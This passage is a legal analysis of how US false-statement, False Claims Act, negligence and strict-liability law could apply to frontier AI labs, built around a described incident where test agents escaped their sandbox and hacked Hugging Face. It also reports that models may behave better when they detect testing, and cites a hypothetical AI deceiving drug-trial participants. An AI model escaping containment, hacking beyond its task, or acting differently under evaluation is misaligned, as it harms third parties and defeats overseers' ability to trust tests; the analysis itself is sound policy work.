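The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. Labs don't have to pass these tests, so a lab that describes its precautions to the centre isn't strictly certifying anything. Lying to the centre can still be a crime, because it is part of the federal government and the federal law on false statements applies even when there is no stated requirement to meet.

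Audit reports fit the definition best, because an auditor compares a company's conduct with written criteria so that others can rely on the result. Illinois will require them from 2028. But under the 2026 White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so a false report would mainly mislead the directors. The auditor has its own professional duties, but a developer that gives it falsified logs may be more culpable.

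### Lying to a federal agency

The U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally*, better known as section 1001, makes it a crime to lie to the federal government. Prosecutors have to prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement, used a false document, or hid a fact by a "trick, scheme, or device";
- the point was material, meaning that it could have influenced an official decision;
- the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully", which the Justice Department has accepted since 2014 means knowing that the conduct was unlawful;
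- the matter was within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government.

The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath and, as with wire fraud, the lie doesn't have to succeed. A lab could therefore commit this crime by lying about a test that harmed nobody.

Section 1001 almost certainly covers false statements that no law required, which matters because most AI safety reporting is voluntary. For matters before Congress, the statute is limited to administrative business, including documents "required by law", and to official investigations and reviews, but it sets no such limit for executive agencies. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), a man falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, and later falsely told the Secret Service that she was involved in a plot to kill the president. Neither agency had asked him for this information.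 The Supreme Court held that section 1001 applied because investigating kidnappings and protecting the president were the agencies' official work. The same reasoning should cover a lab's false statements in a voluntary government review of a new model.

Leaving out a fact is different from stating a false one. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), an official had asked his agency's ethics office for advice about a golf trip and left out relevant facts. A federal appeals court threw out his convictions for concealment because he had no legal duty to disclose those facts. A second jury later convicted him of making false statements. A lab in a voluntary programme can therefore probably leave a sandbox escape out of its report, but it can't write that no escape happened. The difficult cases are in between, such as a report that accurately describes nine tests and omits the tenth.

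Section 1001 is also a federal law, so it generally doesn't cover what a company tells a state. If OpenAI had lied to California's Office of Emergency Services about the July incident, prosecutors would normally have had to charge it under state law.

### Billing the government for something false

The False Claims Act is a mainly civil law that applies when someone seeks federal money with a false claim. Congress passed it in 1863 to deal with suppliers who cheated the Union army. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's damages plus a penalty for each false claim. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum penalty above $28,000 per claim.

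The False Claims Act requires a less culpable state of mind than section 1001 does. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. An executive who signs a compliance statement without asking the security team whether it is true could be liable under the Act and still have a good defence to a section 1001 charge. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed. A developer that thought it was breaking an ambiguous safety clause can't avoid liability by having its lawyers find an innocent reading afterwards.

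Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. Mann notes in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud* that contractors regard these "relators" as bounty hunters. These suits could be the most useful part of the law for AI, because a relator is often an employee who has seen evidence that outsiders lack.

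The false statement can be implicit. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager covered by Massachusetts's Medicaid programme, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her mother and stepfather learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had presented the woman who prescribed her medication as a psychiatrist, but she was a nurse without authority to prescribe unsupervised. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for services such as individual therapy, without mentioning any of this.

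The Court held that a bill like this can be false even if every word on it is accurate, at least where it makes specific representations about the goods or services and the defendant's failure to disclose that it broke a material requirement makes those representations misleading. An invoice for "continuously monitored evaluation of model version 3" would probably be specific enough, but one that only asked for $2 million probably wouldn't.

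The Court called the materiality standard "demanding". A contract can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. In the Court's examples, a supplier who delivers guns that don't shoot knows the defect is material even if the contract never mentions it, but a health contractor that uses foreign staplers, in breach of a clause requiring American ones, shouldn't owe triple damages. Leaky isolation seems closer to the guns if the government is buying a tool to run inside its own networks, and closer to the staplers if it is buying a chatbot to draft press releases.

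An agency's response to a violation is also evidence of whether the requirement was material. If the agency pays in full despite actually knowing of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement isn't material. OpenAI published a detailed account of its containment failures in August 2026. If an agency reads that account and keeps paying, a later claim would be harder to win, but general knowledge that sandboxes can fail is weaker evidence than knowledge that a particular test violated a particular clause.

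Damages depend on what the government paid. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following month OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies access to their chatbots for $1, on which triple damages would be $3.

### How a contract makes a voluntary standard binding

Recent cybersecurity cases show how an AI safety standard could acquire legal force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-171, a list of security controls for companies that handle sensitive government information. The list is not binding by itself, but a standard clause in defence contracts requires contractors to implement it, and other clauses require them to file a score for how well they have done so.

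LOGZONE, a small logistics company in Alabama, had two Navy contracts with these clauses. It gave itself 110, the highest possible score. Government assessors then gave it −170, on a scale that goes down to −203, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). The company had received about $682,000 under the contracts and agreed in June 2026 to pay about $507,000, half of it as restitution. The settlement papers mention no whistleblower.

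In September the Justice Department announced a larger settlement with Honeywell Aerospace, which agreed to pay just over $2 million in a case about the cybersecurity terms of a defence contract (Wulf, Belk and Tarosky, 2026, *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) shows that a whistleblower was involved and claims a share of the settlement.

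The settlement closest to a sandbox dispute involved research at Georgia Tech. The government alleged that the university's contracting arm had filed a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. The Defense Department had made filing a score a condition of the contracts, and this one described a "fictitious" environment, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. The contracting arm paid $875,000 to settle in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000 to Resolve Civil Cyber-Fraud*. A lab would be doing much the same thing if it certified an idealised test environment while its engineers used a different one with more open connections.

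A company can face claims over false security assurances even if nobody has broken into its systems. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025 over claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with known security flaws while falsely saying that its software met recognised standards. IAPP, a privacy organisation, notes that the case involved no data breach. Health Net and its parent Centene paid $11.25 million the same year over allegations that they had, among other things, ignored warnings from auditors and their own staff, according to White & Case. All of these companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true or whether the requirements were material.

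An agency could do the same for AI by stating in a contract that the supplier "shall follow its published safety framework". The voluntary commitment would then become a contractual duty, and a bill that implied compliance could be a false claim if the supplier had not complied. The clause could equally cite the minimum internal standards due under the White House accord.

However, the standard's wording would matter more than the clause. SP 800-171 works in court because it lists specific controls that an assessor can mark as present or absent. NIST's voluntary 2023 guidance on general AI risk mostly describes good management, so an assessor would probably struggle to use it to give a company a score like −170. A useful containment standard would need requirements like "test machines accept no outbound connections" and "a person reviews every high-severity alert within an hour".

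### Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise

Three cases show how prosecutors deal with companies that mislead a safety or environmental regulator. Prosecutors charged none of the companies under section 1001 itself, because closely related offences fitted better.

Volkswagen couldn't design a diesel engine that both met American limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to buyers, so its engineers wrote software that recognised the standard laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, and after researchers found the discrepancy in 2014, employees gave regulators false explanations for more than 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

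In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements (U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions*). It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in related civil settlements, and accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor. Prosecutors had indicted six executives and employees that January, and one of them, Oliver Schmidt, later received seven years in prison.

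Frontier AI models can often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in real use. Volkswagen's engineers built this behaviour into their cars deliberately, but in a model it can emerge from training without anyone intending it. A lab isn't lying merely by having such a model, but it comes close to doing what Volkswagen did if it presents good test results to a regulator as evidence of normal behaviour while knowing that the model acts differently when it doesn't detect a test.

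In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. As a result, the FAA left MCAS out of its pilot training requirements. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms. Only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Airlines received $1.77 billion, and $500 million went into a fund for the victims' families, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing to Pay $2.5 Billion to Resolve Charges*.

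The case did not lead to a conviction. According to the timeline in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, prosecutors concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the government settled for a non-prosecution agreement, which required Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families. Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that a conviction could have endangered Boeing's status as a federal contractor.

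O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but held that he had no authority to reject it because prosecutors hadn't acted in bad faith, according to Claims Journal (2025). The families' challenge failed in the Fifth Circuit (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The only individual prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022. Boeing therefore paid billions without being convicted. A frontier developer with large government contracts could probably make the same argument about the consequences of a conviction.

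**Cruise.** On 2 October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and its written report left out the dragging. Employees had tried to show the regulator a video on the morning of the report, but the part showing the dragging didn't play. They sent a copy the same day, but Cruise did not correct that report or the one it filed ten days after the crash.

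Cruise admitted to submitting a false record to influence a federal investigation and received a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement with a supervised safety programme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA had separately fined the company $1.5 million, and Cruise had lost its state permit, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a sandbox escape, because the false report concerned a single incident with an autonomous system. It also shows that handing over the raw evidence doesn't excuse a misleading summary.

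In all three cases, a federal regulator already required the information. Volkswagen couldn't sell its cars without certification, Boeing needed the FAA's evaluation before airlines could train their pilots, and a standing order required Cruise to report crashes. Without these duties, the companies could have said nothing. No equivalent federal regulator requires frontier developers to report how they train and test their models, so they have far fewer occasions to commit these offences.

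An investigation can create such an occasion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* records Uber's admission that its staff concealed a large breach from the FTC while the agency was investigating the company's data security. A jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstruction in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic have been in a similar position since October, when the FTC demanded documents about their security incidents.

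The European Union relies less on criminal intent. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a general-purpose model provider that intentionally or negligently answers a request for information with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main duties.

### One false statement under different facts

Suppose a lab has a contract to supply a coding agent to a federal agency. The contract requires the lab to test each version in isolation and under constant monitoring. The head of security signs a statement that the latest version's tests met both conditions, and the lab attaches it to an invoice for $2 million. The head of security knew that agents had reached the internet twice during the tests and that nobody had watched the alerts at weekends.

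The statement violates section 1001. It also supports a False Claims Act claim for up to $6 million plus penalties, if containment actually mattered to the agency. Changing a single fact can change the outcome.

| Change | Section 1001 | False Claims Act | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Applies | Applies | Wire fraud; breach of contract |
| No agency: the lab makes the statement only to the public and private customers | Disappears | Disappears | Deceptive practice; ordinary fraud; the state bans on false safety statements |
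| No knowledge: the lab checked properly and believed the statement | Disappears | Disappears | Breach of contract |
| No contract: the lab volunteers the statement in an unpaid government review | Applies | Disappears | The state bans on false safety statements |

In the row on knowledge, the result depends on how little the lab knew. If the head of security signed without checking, the criminal case would be weak, but there would still be a claim under the False Claims Act, which requires only reckless disregard. If junior engineers knew about the escapes and the head of security didn't, the result could depend on whether a court treats the engineers' knowledge as the company's.

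The assurances that the California Attorney General is suing OpenAI over belong in the row with no agency, because there is no public evidence that the company gave them to a federal agency. If OpenAI repeats them in its answers to the FTC's inquiry, knowing they are false, it commits a federal crime.

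## Negligence and strict liability

Fraud law wouldn't help Hugging Face, so its most natural claim over the July break-in would be negligence, which requires carelessness but not a lie. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only tort (civil wrong) that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Strict liability might also apply, but no court appears to have imposed it on AI development.

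A plaintiff suing for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by being careless, that the breach caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

### Duty, and the problem of purely financial loss

People and companies generally owe others a duty to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable injury or property damage. The duty doesn't depend on a sale or a contract, so a developer already owes it while training or testing a model. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law.

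A plaintiff should have little trouble proving foreseeability on the July facts. A lab that gives agents hacking tasks can't easily claim it never considered the owners of other computers. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", although his suit doesn't include a negligence claim.

The type of loss is a bigger problem, because the duty mostly covers bodily injury and property damage and extends to purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses sued a gas company for income they lost after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims because the leak hadn't injured the owners or damaged their property.

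If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, the duty would clearly cover the deaths. It is less clear whether the duty would cover Hugging Face's losses, which were probably mainly the costs of investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and rebuilding systems. The agents copied four private repositories, but copying leaves the original intact, and American courts disagree (mostly in insurance cases) about whether even corrupted data counts as property damage. A company that only lost business while Hugging Face made repairs would be in much the same position as the shops near the gas leak. Civil claims under hacking law partly avoid this problem because they can cover the cost of responding to an intrusion.

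Current negligence law usually gives nothing to a customer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap the "remedial black-hole problem". He proposes that courts require developers to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as breaking into servers. A court would have to extend his proposal to agents that escape, but there is no obvious reason to treat developers more leniently when an agent escapes than when they release it.

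### Breach and the Learned Hand test

The best-known test for carelessness comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who skips a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss the accident would cause (L), or B < P × L.

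Suppose a lab could seal its test network and have someone watch the alerts for $2 million a year. Without these measures, there is a 10% chance each year that agents escape and do $50 million of damage. With them, the chance is 1%. The measures reduce the expected damage by $4.5 million a year (9% of $50 million), which is more than they cost, so a lab that goes without them is careless. Slower research also counts as a cost. If sealing the network caused $3 million of delays each year, the total cost would be $5 million and the lab could reasonably go without the measures.

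Ramakrishnan gives an example with much higher stakes, in which a developer chooses among three safety regimes to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. The last two columns show the Hand test applied to his figures.

| Safety regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm this step avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | | |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion |
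| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million |

Each step avoids far more harm than it costs, so a developer that stops short of the comprehensive regime is negligent. But nobody knows whether the initial risk is 2%. If all the probabilities were a thousand times smaller, the basic regime would avoid only $2 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million, and the developer could reasonably do nothing. Well-informed people disagree about catastrophic risk from AI by at least a factor of a thousand, so for the largest dangers the formula's result depends mostly on the probability assumed.

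In practice, juries don't have to calculate anything. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The formula is most useful for cheap precautions, where a rough estimate is good enough. OpenAI already had an automatic system for reviewing agents' actions but didn't use it in the July tests. If extending it to those tests would have cost $100,000 and a break-in would cost $10 million, cutting the chance of a break-in by one percentage point would have justified the expense. After agents had reached the internet in May and taken control of an internal service by early July, it would be hard to argue that the system would have reduced the chance by less than that.

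Scholars disagree about whether the decision to build a dangerous model can be negligent. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares it with driving, where a court asks after a crash whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. He expects courts to judge AI developers just as narrowly. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead despite a serious remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and an English judge's remark that if cricket can't be played somewhere without substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

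Ramakrishnan seems right about tests. A jury could find that OpenAI should not have restarted its tests on 7 July, and it would not have to decide whether frontier AI should exist. Weil is probably right that most courts would hesitate to call a whole training programme negligent if its developer had followed the best known practices.

### What a voluntary commitment proves

Hand also wrote the leading opinion on industry custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats had each lost a coal barge in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radio receivers, which would have picked up the weather warnings. Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution, and "universal disregard" of a necessary precaution doesn't excuse omitting it.

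OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified would be a weak defence to negligence. The similar intrusions at Anthropic and Meta are evidence of what was normal, but a jury could decide that normal practice was careless. Falling below normal practice is usually worse for a defendant. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

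A developer's own commitments can also serve as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury should have seen a police department's rules on emergency driving when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. Such rules don't settle the question. In 2002 Indiana's Supreme Court overturned a verdict for a customer who had slipped in a puddle at a Wal-Mart, because the trial judge had told jurors to treat the store's manual as evidence of ordinary care. The court reasoned that a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does and shouldn't be penalized for doing so. A developer could make the same argument about its safety framework, but it would not be very convincing if the framework had described the precaution the developer skipped as the minimum for safe testing.

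California's rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later repairs, such as the safeguards OpenAI added after July, to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise leave dangers in place until a trial was over. Many courts don't extend that protection to the findings of an investigation.

Commitments are probably most useful as proof that the developer foresaw the risk. A company that promised to test its models for hacking ability and loss of control can't plausibly claim that nobody had thought of those risks. The vague wording of many pledges matters less for this purpose, because the plaintiff only has to show that the company knew about the danger.

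A promise can also create a duty if other people rely on it. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground because the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse had gone out. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but the Supreme Court held that once it had chosen to, and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. Suppose a lab promises to tell cloud companies within an hour if its agents escape, and a company relies on that promise and cuts back its own monitoring. If nobody at the lab reads the alerts, the company would have a decent argument that the lab had assumed a duty to it.

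The usual rule for such undertakings covers only physical harm. It also requires that the defendant's carelessness increased the risk, that the victim relied on the undertaking, or that the defendant took over someone else's duty to the victim. Courts have also been reluctant to treat a promise as an undertaking when the defendant never began to carry it out. No public evidence shows that Hugging Face weakened its defences because of anything OpenAI had promised, so a claim on this basis looks weak on the July facts.

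*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and claims that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". It relies on the tugboat case and gives NIST's framework for managing AI risk as an example. The claim is about half right, since a standard can influence a verdict, and the fear of a verdict can influence a company long before any trial. But the tugboat case shows that judges can demand more care than an industry usually takes, not that any written standard is binding. A voluntary standard has no effect in court until someone sues over a loss that tort law covers, and even then the jury can reject it. No court appears to have relied on one against a frontier developer.

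Breaking a statute is stronger evidence of negligence, because courts often presume negligence when the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. A California developer that violated the framework it published under SB 53 might face this presumption after a catastrophe. Hugging Face would have more trouble using it, because SB 53 mainly addresses much larger harms.

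### Causation and other people's crimes

A plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the damage its model did. If a lab skipped a week of safety testing, the plaintiff must show that the testing would have found the flaw and led the lab to fix it. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models may make this difficult to prove. Ramakrishnan answers that judges relax rules that would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. When a product lacks a proper warning, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded one.

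Causation looks comparatively easy to prove for July. Agents were back on the internet by the day after testing resumed, and OpenAI itself found that its automatic review would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI could argue that more warnings wouldn't have helped, because staff had let the run continue after the alert on 27 June, but it presumably wouldn't want to tell a jury that its staff ignored warnings.

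OpenAI's better argument is that Hugging Face shares the blame, because the agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Under California's comparative fault rule, a victim that is 20% responsible for a $10 million loss recovers $8 million.

Causation is harder to prove when a criminal misuses a model. Suppose a thief steals the weights of an unreleased model from a poorly secured server and uses the model to attack a power grid. The developer usually isn't liable if the crime was unforeseeable, but may be if it was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from AI companies and researchers will help plaintiffs show that misuse was foreseeable. But they note that courts have sometimes shielded gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, because they considered such liability socially undesirable or hard to administer. The July incident is a much simpler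 case because no outside criminal intervened between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Near misses, secret evidence and settlements

Creating a danger does not give rise to a negligence claim unless it causes damage. If the agents had stopped after reaching the internet in May, no outsider could have sued OpenAI for negligence, however reckless the tests had been. A lab that runs a hundred badly isolated tests and causes damage in one of them faces a negligence claim only for that one.

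Some victims won't know that they have a claim. In an example from van der Merwe and colleagues, a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI was involved. Even a plaintiff who knows which model caused the harm may not know what precautions its developer took. A lawsuit lets the plaintiff demand documents, but that is slow and expensive.

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to reduce this burden. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or that clearly contradicts what its developer wanted, a jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Courts already allow similar inferences in some cases, such as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. The July break-in seems to fit the doctrine,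 since OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only inside the test.

Most strong claims settle, so few produce rulings that would guide other developers. In 2025 a federal judge let a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide proceed. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases, before any appeal court could decide what a chatbot developer owes its users. Hugging Face's decision to work with OpenAI likewise kept the courts from ruling on liability for testing. Even when cases reach judges, they can take years to develop new rules, much longer than a training run lasts.

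### The defence that the AI acted on its own

Since 1 January 2026, *California Civil Code § 1714.46* (2025) has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Lawyers usually call the law AB 316, after the bill that created it. It doesn't require the model to be on sale, so it can apply to training and testing.

AB 316 is mostly a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyzed an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning by arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument in a Canadian tribunal after its chatbot misled a passenger about a bereavement fare. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity" but still had to pay the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars.

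The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that AB 316 would exclude any evidence of how an AI system had behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). The final text, *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, lets defendants raise any other affirmative defence and present evidence on causation and foreseeability.

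OpenAI therefore couldn't defend itself in a California court by saying that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that it isn't responsible for them. It could still use many of the same facts to argue that it wasn't careless, because no reasonable lab would have expected agents to behave that way. The plaintiff still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law on 29 September 2026, invoking AB 316. It says that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). One difficulty is that AB 316 concerns harm "to the plaintiff", while the breached servers belonged to Hugging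 Face.

### When an activity is abnormally dangerous

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite pays for the damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts decide which activities carry this strict liability, and many use six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. They weigh the factors together, and no single one is decisive.

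| Restatement factor | Applied to training and testing |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk of some harm | Fairly strong for hacking tests, since several labs have reported intrusions; weaker for routine training |
| A likelihood that the harm will be great | Disputed; the known damage is modest, but the worst case is severe |
| Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk | Disputed, and probably the most important factor |
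| The activity is not common | Strong for now, because only a few companies train frontier models |
| The activity is inappropriate to the place | Hard to apply to the internet; a test network with an open connection is perhaps like blasting in a city |
| The danger outweighs the activity's value to the community | Weak for AI research as a whole; stronger for a badly isolated test |

The American Law Institute's Third Restatement reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be common.

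Because of the factor about reasonable care, evidence that OpenAI could easily have contained its agents would hurt a strict liability claim, though it would help a negligence claim. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. A plaintiff can bring both claims and see which one the evidence supports, but the July incident looks more like that preventable leak than like an explosion that happens despite reasonable care.

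Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argued for strict liability eight days after OpenAI announced the incident. In his view, AI companies' own descriptions of their models imply a danger to other people's computers that no precaution can fully remove. He also thinks strict liability would spare juries from deciphering cutting-edge research to decide what care was reasonable. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for physical harm, not data theft, so it would share one of negligence's main weaknesses in a case like Hugging Face's.

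Courts usually don't impose this kind of strict liability on the maker of a dangerous thing once the maker has sold it. A rifle manufacturer, for example, isn't strictly liable for every shooting. This is a serious obstacle to claims over released models, but a much smaller one to claims over internal tests, where the developer still controls and uses the model.

### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

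Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous. He argues mainly that alignment remains an unsolved technical problem, so a developer could follow every established practice and still build something unsafe. The developer might then owe nothing under negligence law. Strict liability would give it a reason to find better precautions than the industry's, or to wait until they exist.

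He doesn't expect this to hold back useful AI much. If a model's benefits greatly exceed its risks, the developer and its customers can afford to pay for the occasional accident. Liability seriously slows developers only when the expected damage approaches the benefits, and he thinks they ought to slow down then.

Ordinary damages can't deter the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay for a million deaths and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil proposes that when a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court should also make the developer pay punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The system's willingness to deceive comes to light while the damage is still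 small enough to compensate.

The idea depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose courts can collect at most $10 billion from a company. If there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, charging the full $10 billion for each would cover a $10 trillion disaster. If there are only ten, it would cover $100 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, society may need something like the approval system for new drugs instead, and that courts would need much better methods for estimating the risk.

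The July incident is a plausible near miss, since agents that can break into Hugging Face could presumably break into somewhere more dangerous. But the US Constitution limits the punitive damages a court could award for it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be valid. If Hugging Face had lost $5 million, that would suggest a maximum punitive award of around $45 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Courts can consider the greater harm that a defendant nearly caused the plaintiff, but most of the danger that worries Weil is to other people. A state couldn't remove these limits by statute.

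### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature could impose strict liability without waiting for courts to apply the six factors. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes this for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Strict liability would apply when a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over any 12 months.

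The bill would let victims and attorneys general sue without proving carelessness or a defect. All frontier developers that contributed to a model would be jointly liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives. Like AB 316, the bill would rule out the defence that a model acted on its own. It would also void contracts that make smaller companies cover a frontier developer's liability.

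The high thresholds address the concern that strict liability would punish developers for ordinary mishaps. But because of them, the bill would not have helped Hugging Face. The bill also has no equivalent of Weil's charge for near misses. A developer that caused several small break-ins would face strict liability only if the break-ins together amounted to a catastrophe within a year.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

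Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because AI developers who pay for every harm their models cause but capture only part of the benefit will hold back useful abilities. A model that explains safe doses of a common medicine might help thousands of people but also one who intends self-harm, and strict liability for that person's death could lead the developer to make the model refuse everyone. Weil would use subsidies to reward the wider benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target subsidies precisely enough, since the developer would still save money by making the model refuse that question.

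This objection is strong for released models but weaker for unsafe training, because sealing a test network doesn't stop anyone from getting medical advice. The public benefits from knowing what a dangerous model can do, but strict liability for escapes would mostly encourage labs to run the same tests in better sandboxes.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability works badly when the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay. In his example of the three safety regimes, the developer is worth $5 billion and can't lose more than that, so cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is worth $50 million to it. The advanced regime cuts the risk further, to 0.5%, which is worth only another $25 million to the developer but costs it another $40 million. Under strict liability, a purely self-interested developer would therefore stop at the basic regime, but under negligence it would pay for the advanced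 one if doing so reliably protected it from liability.

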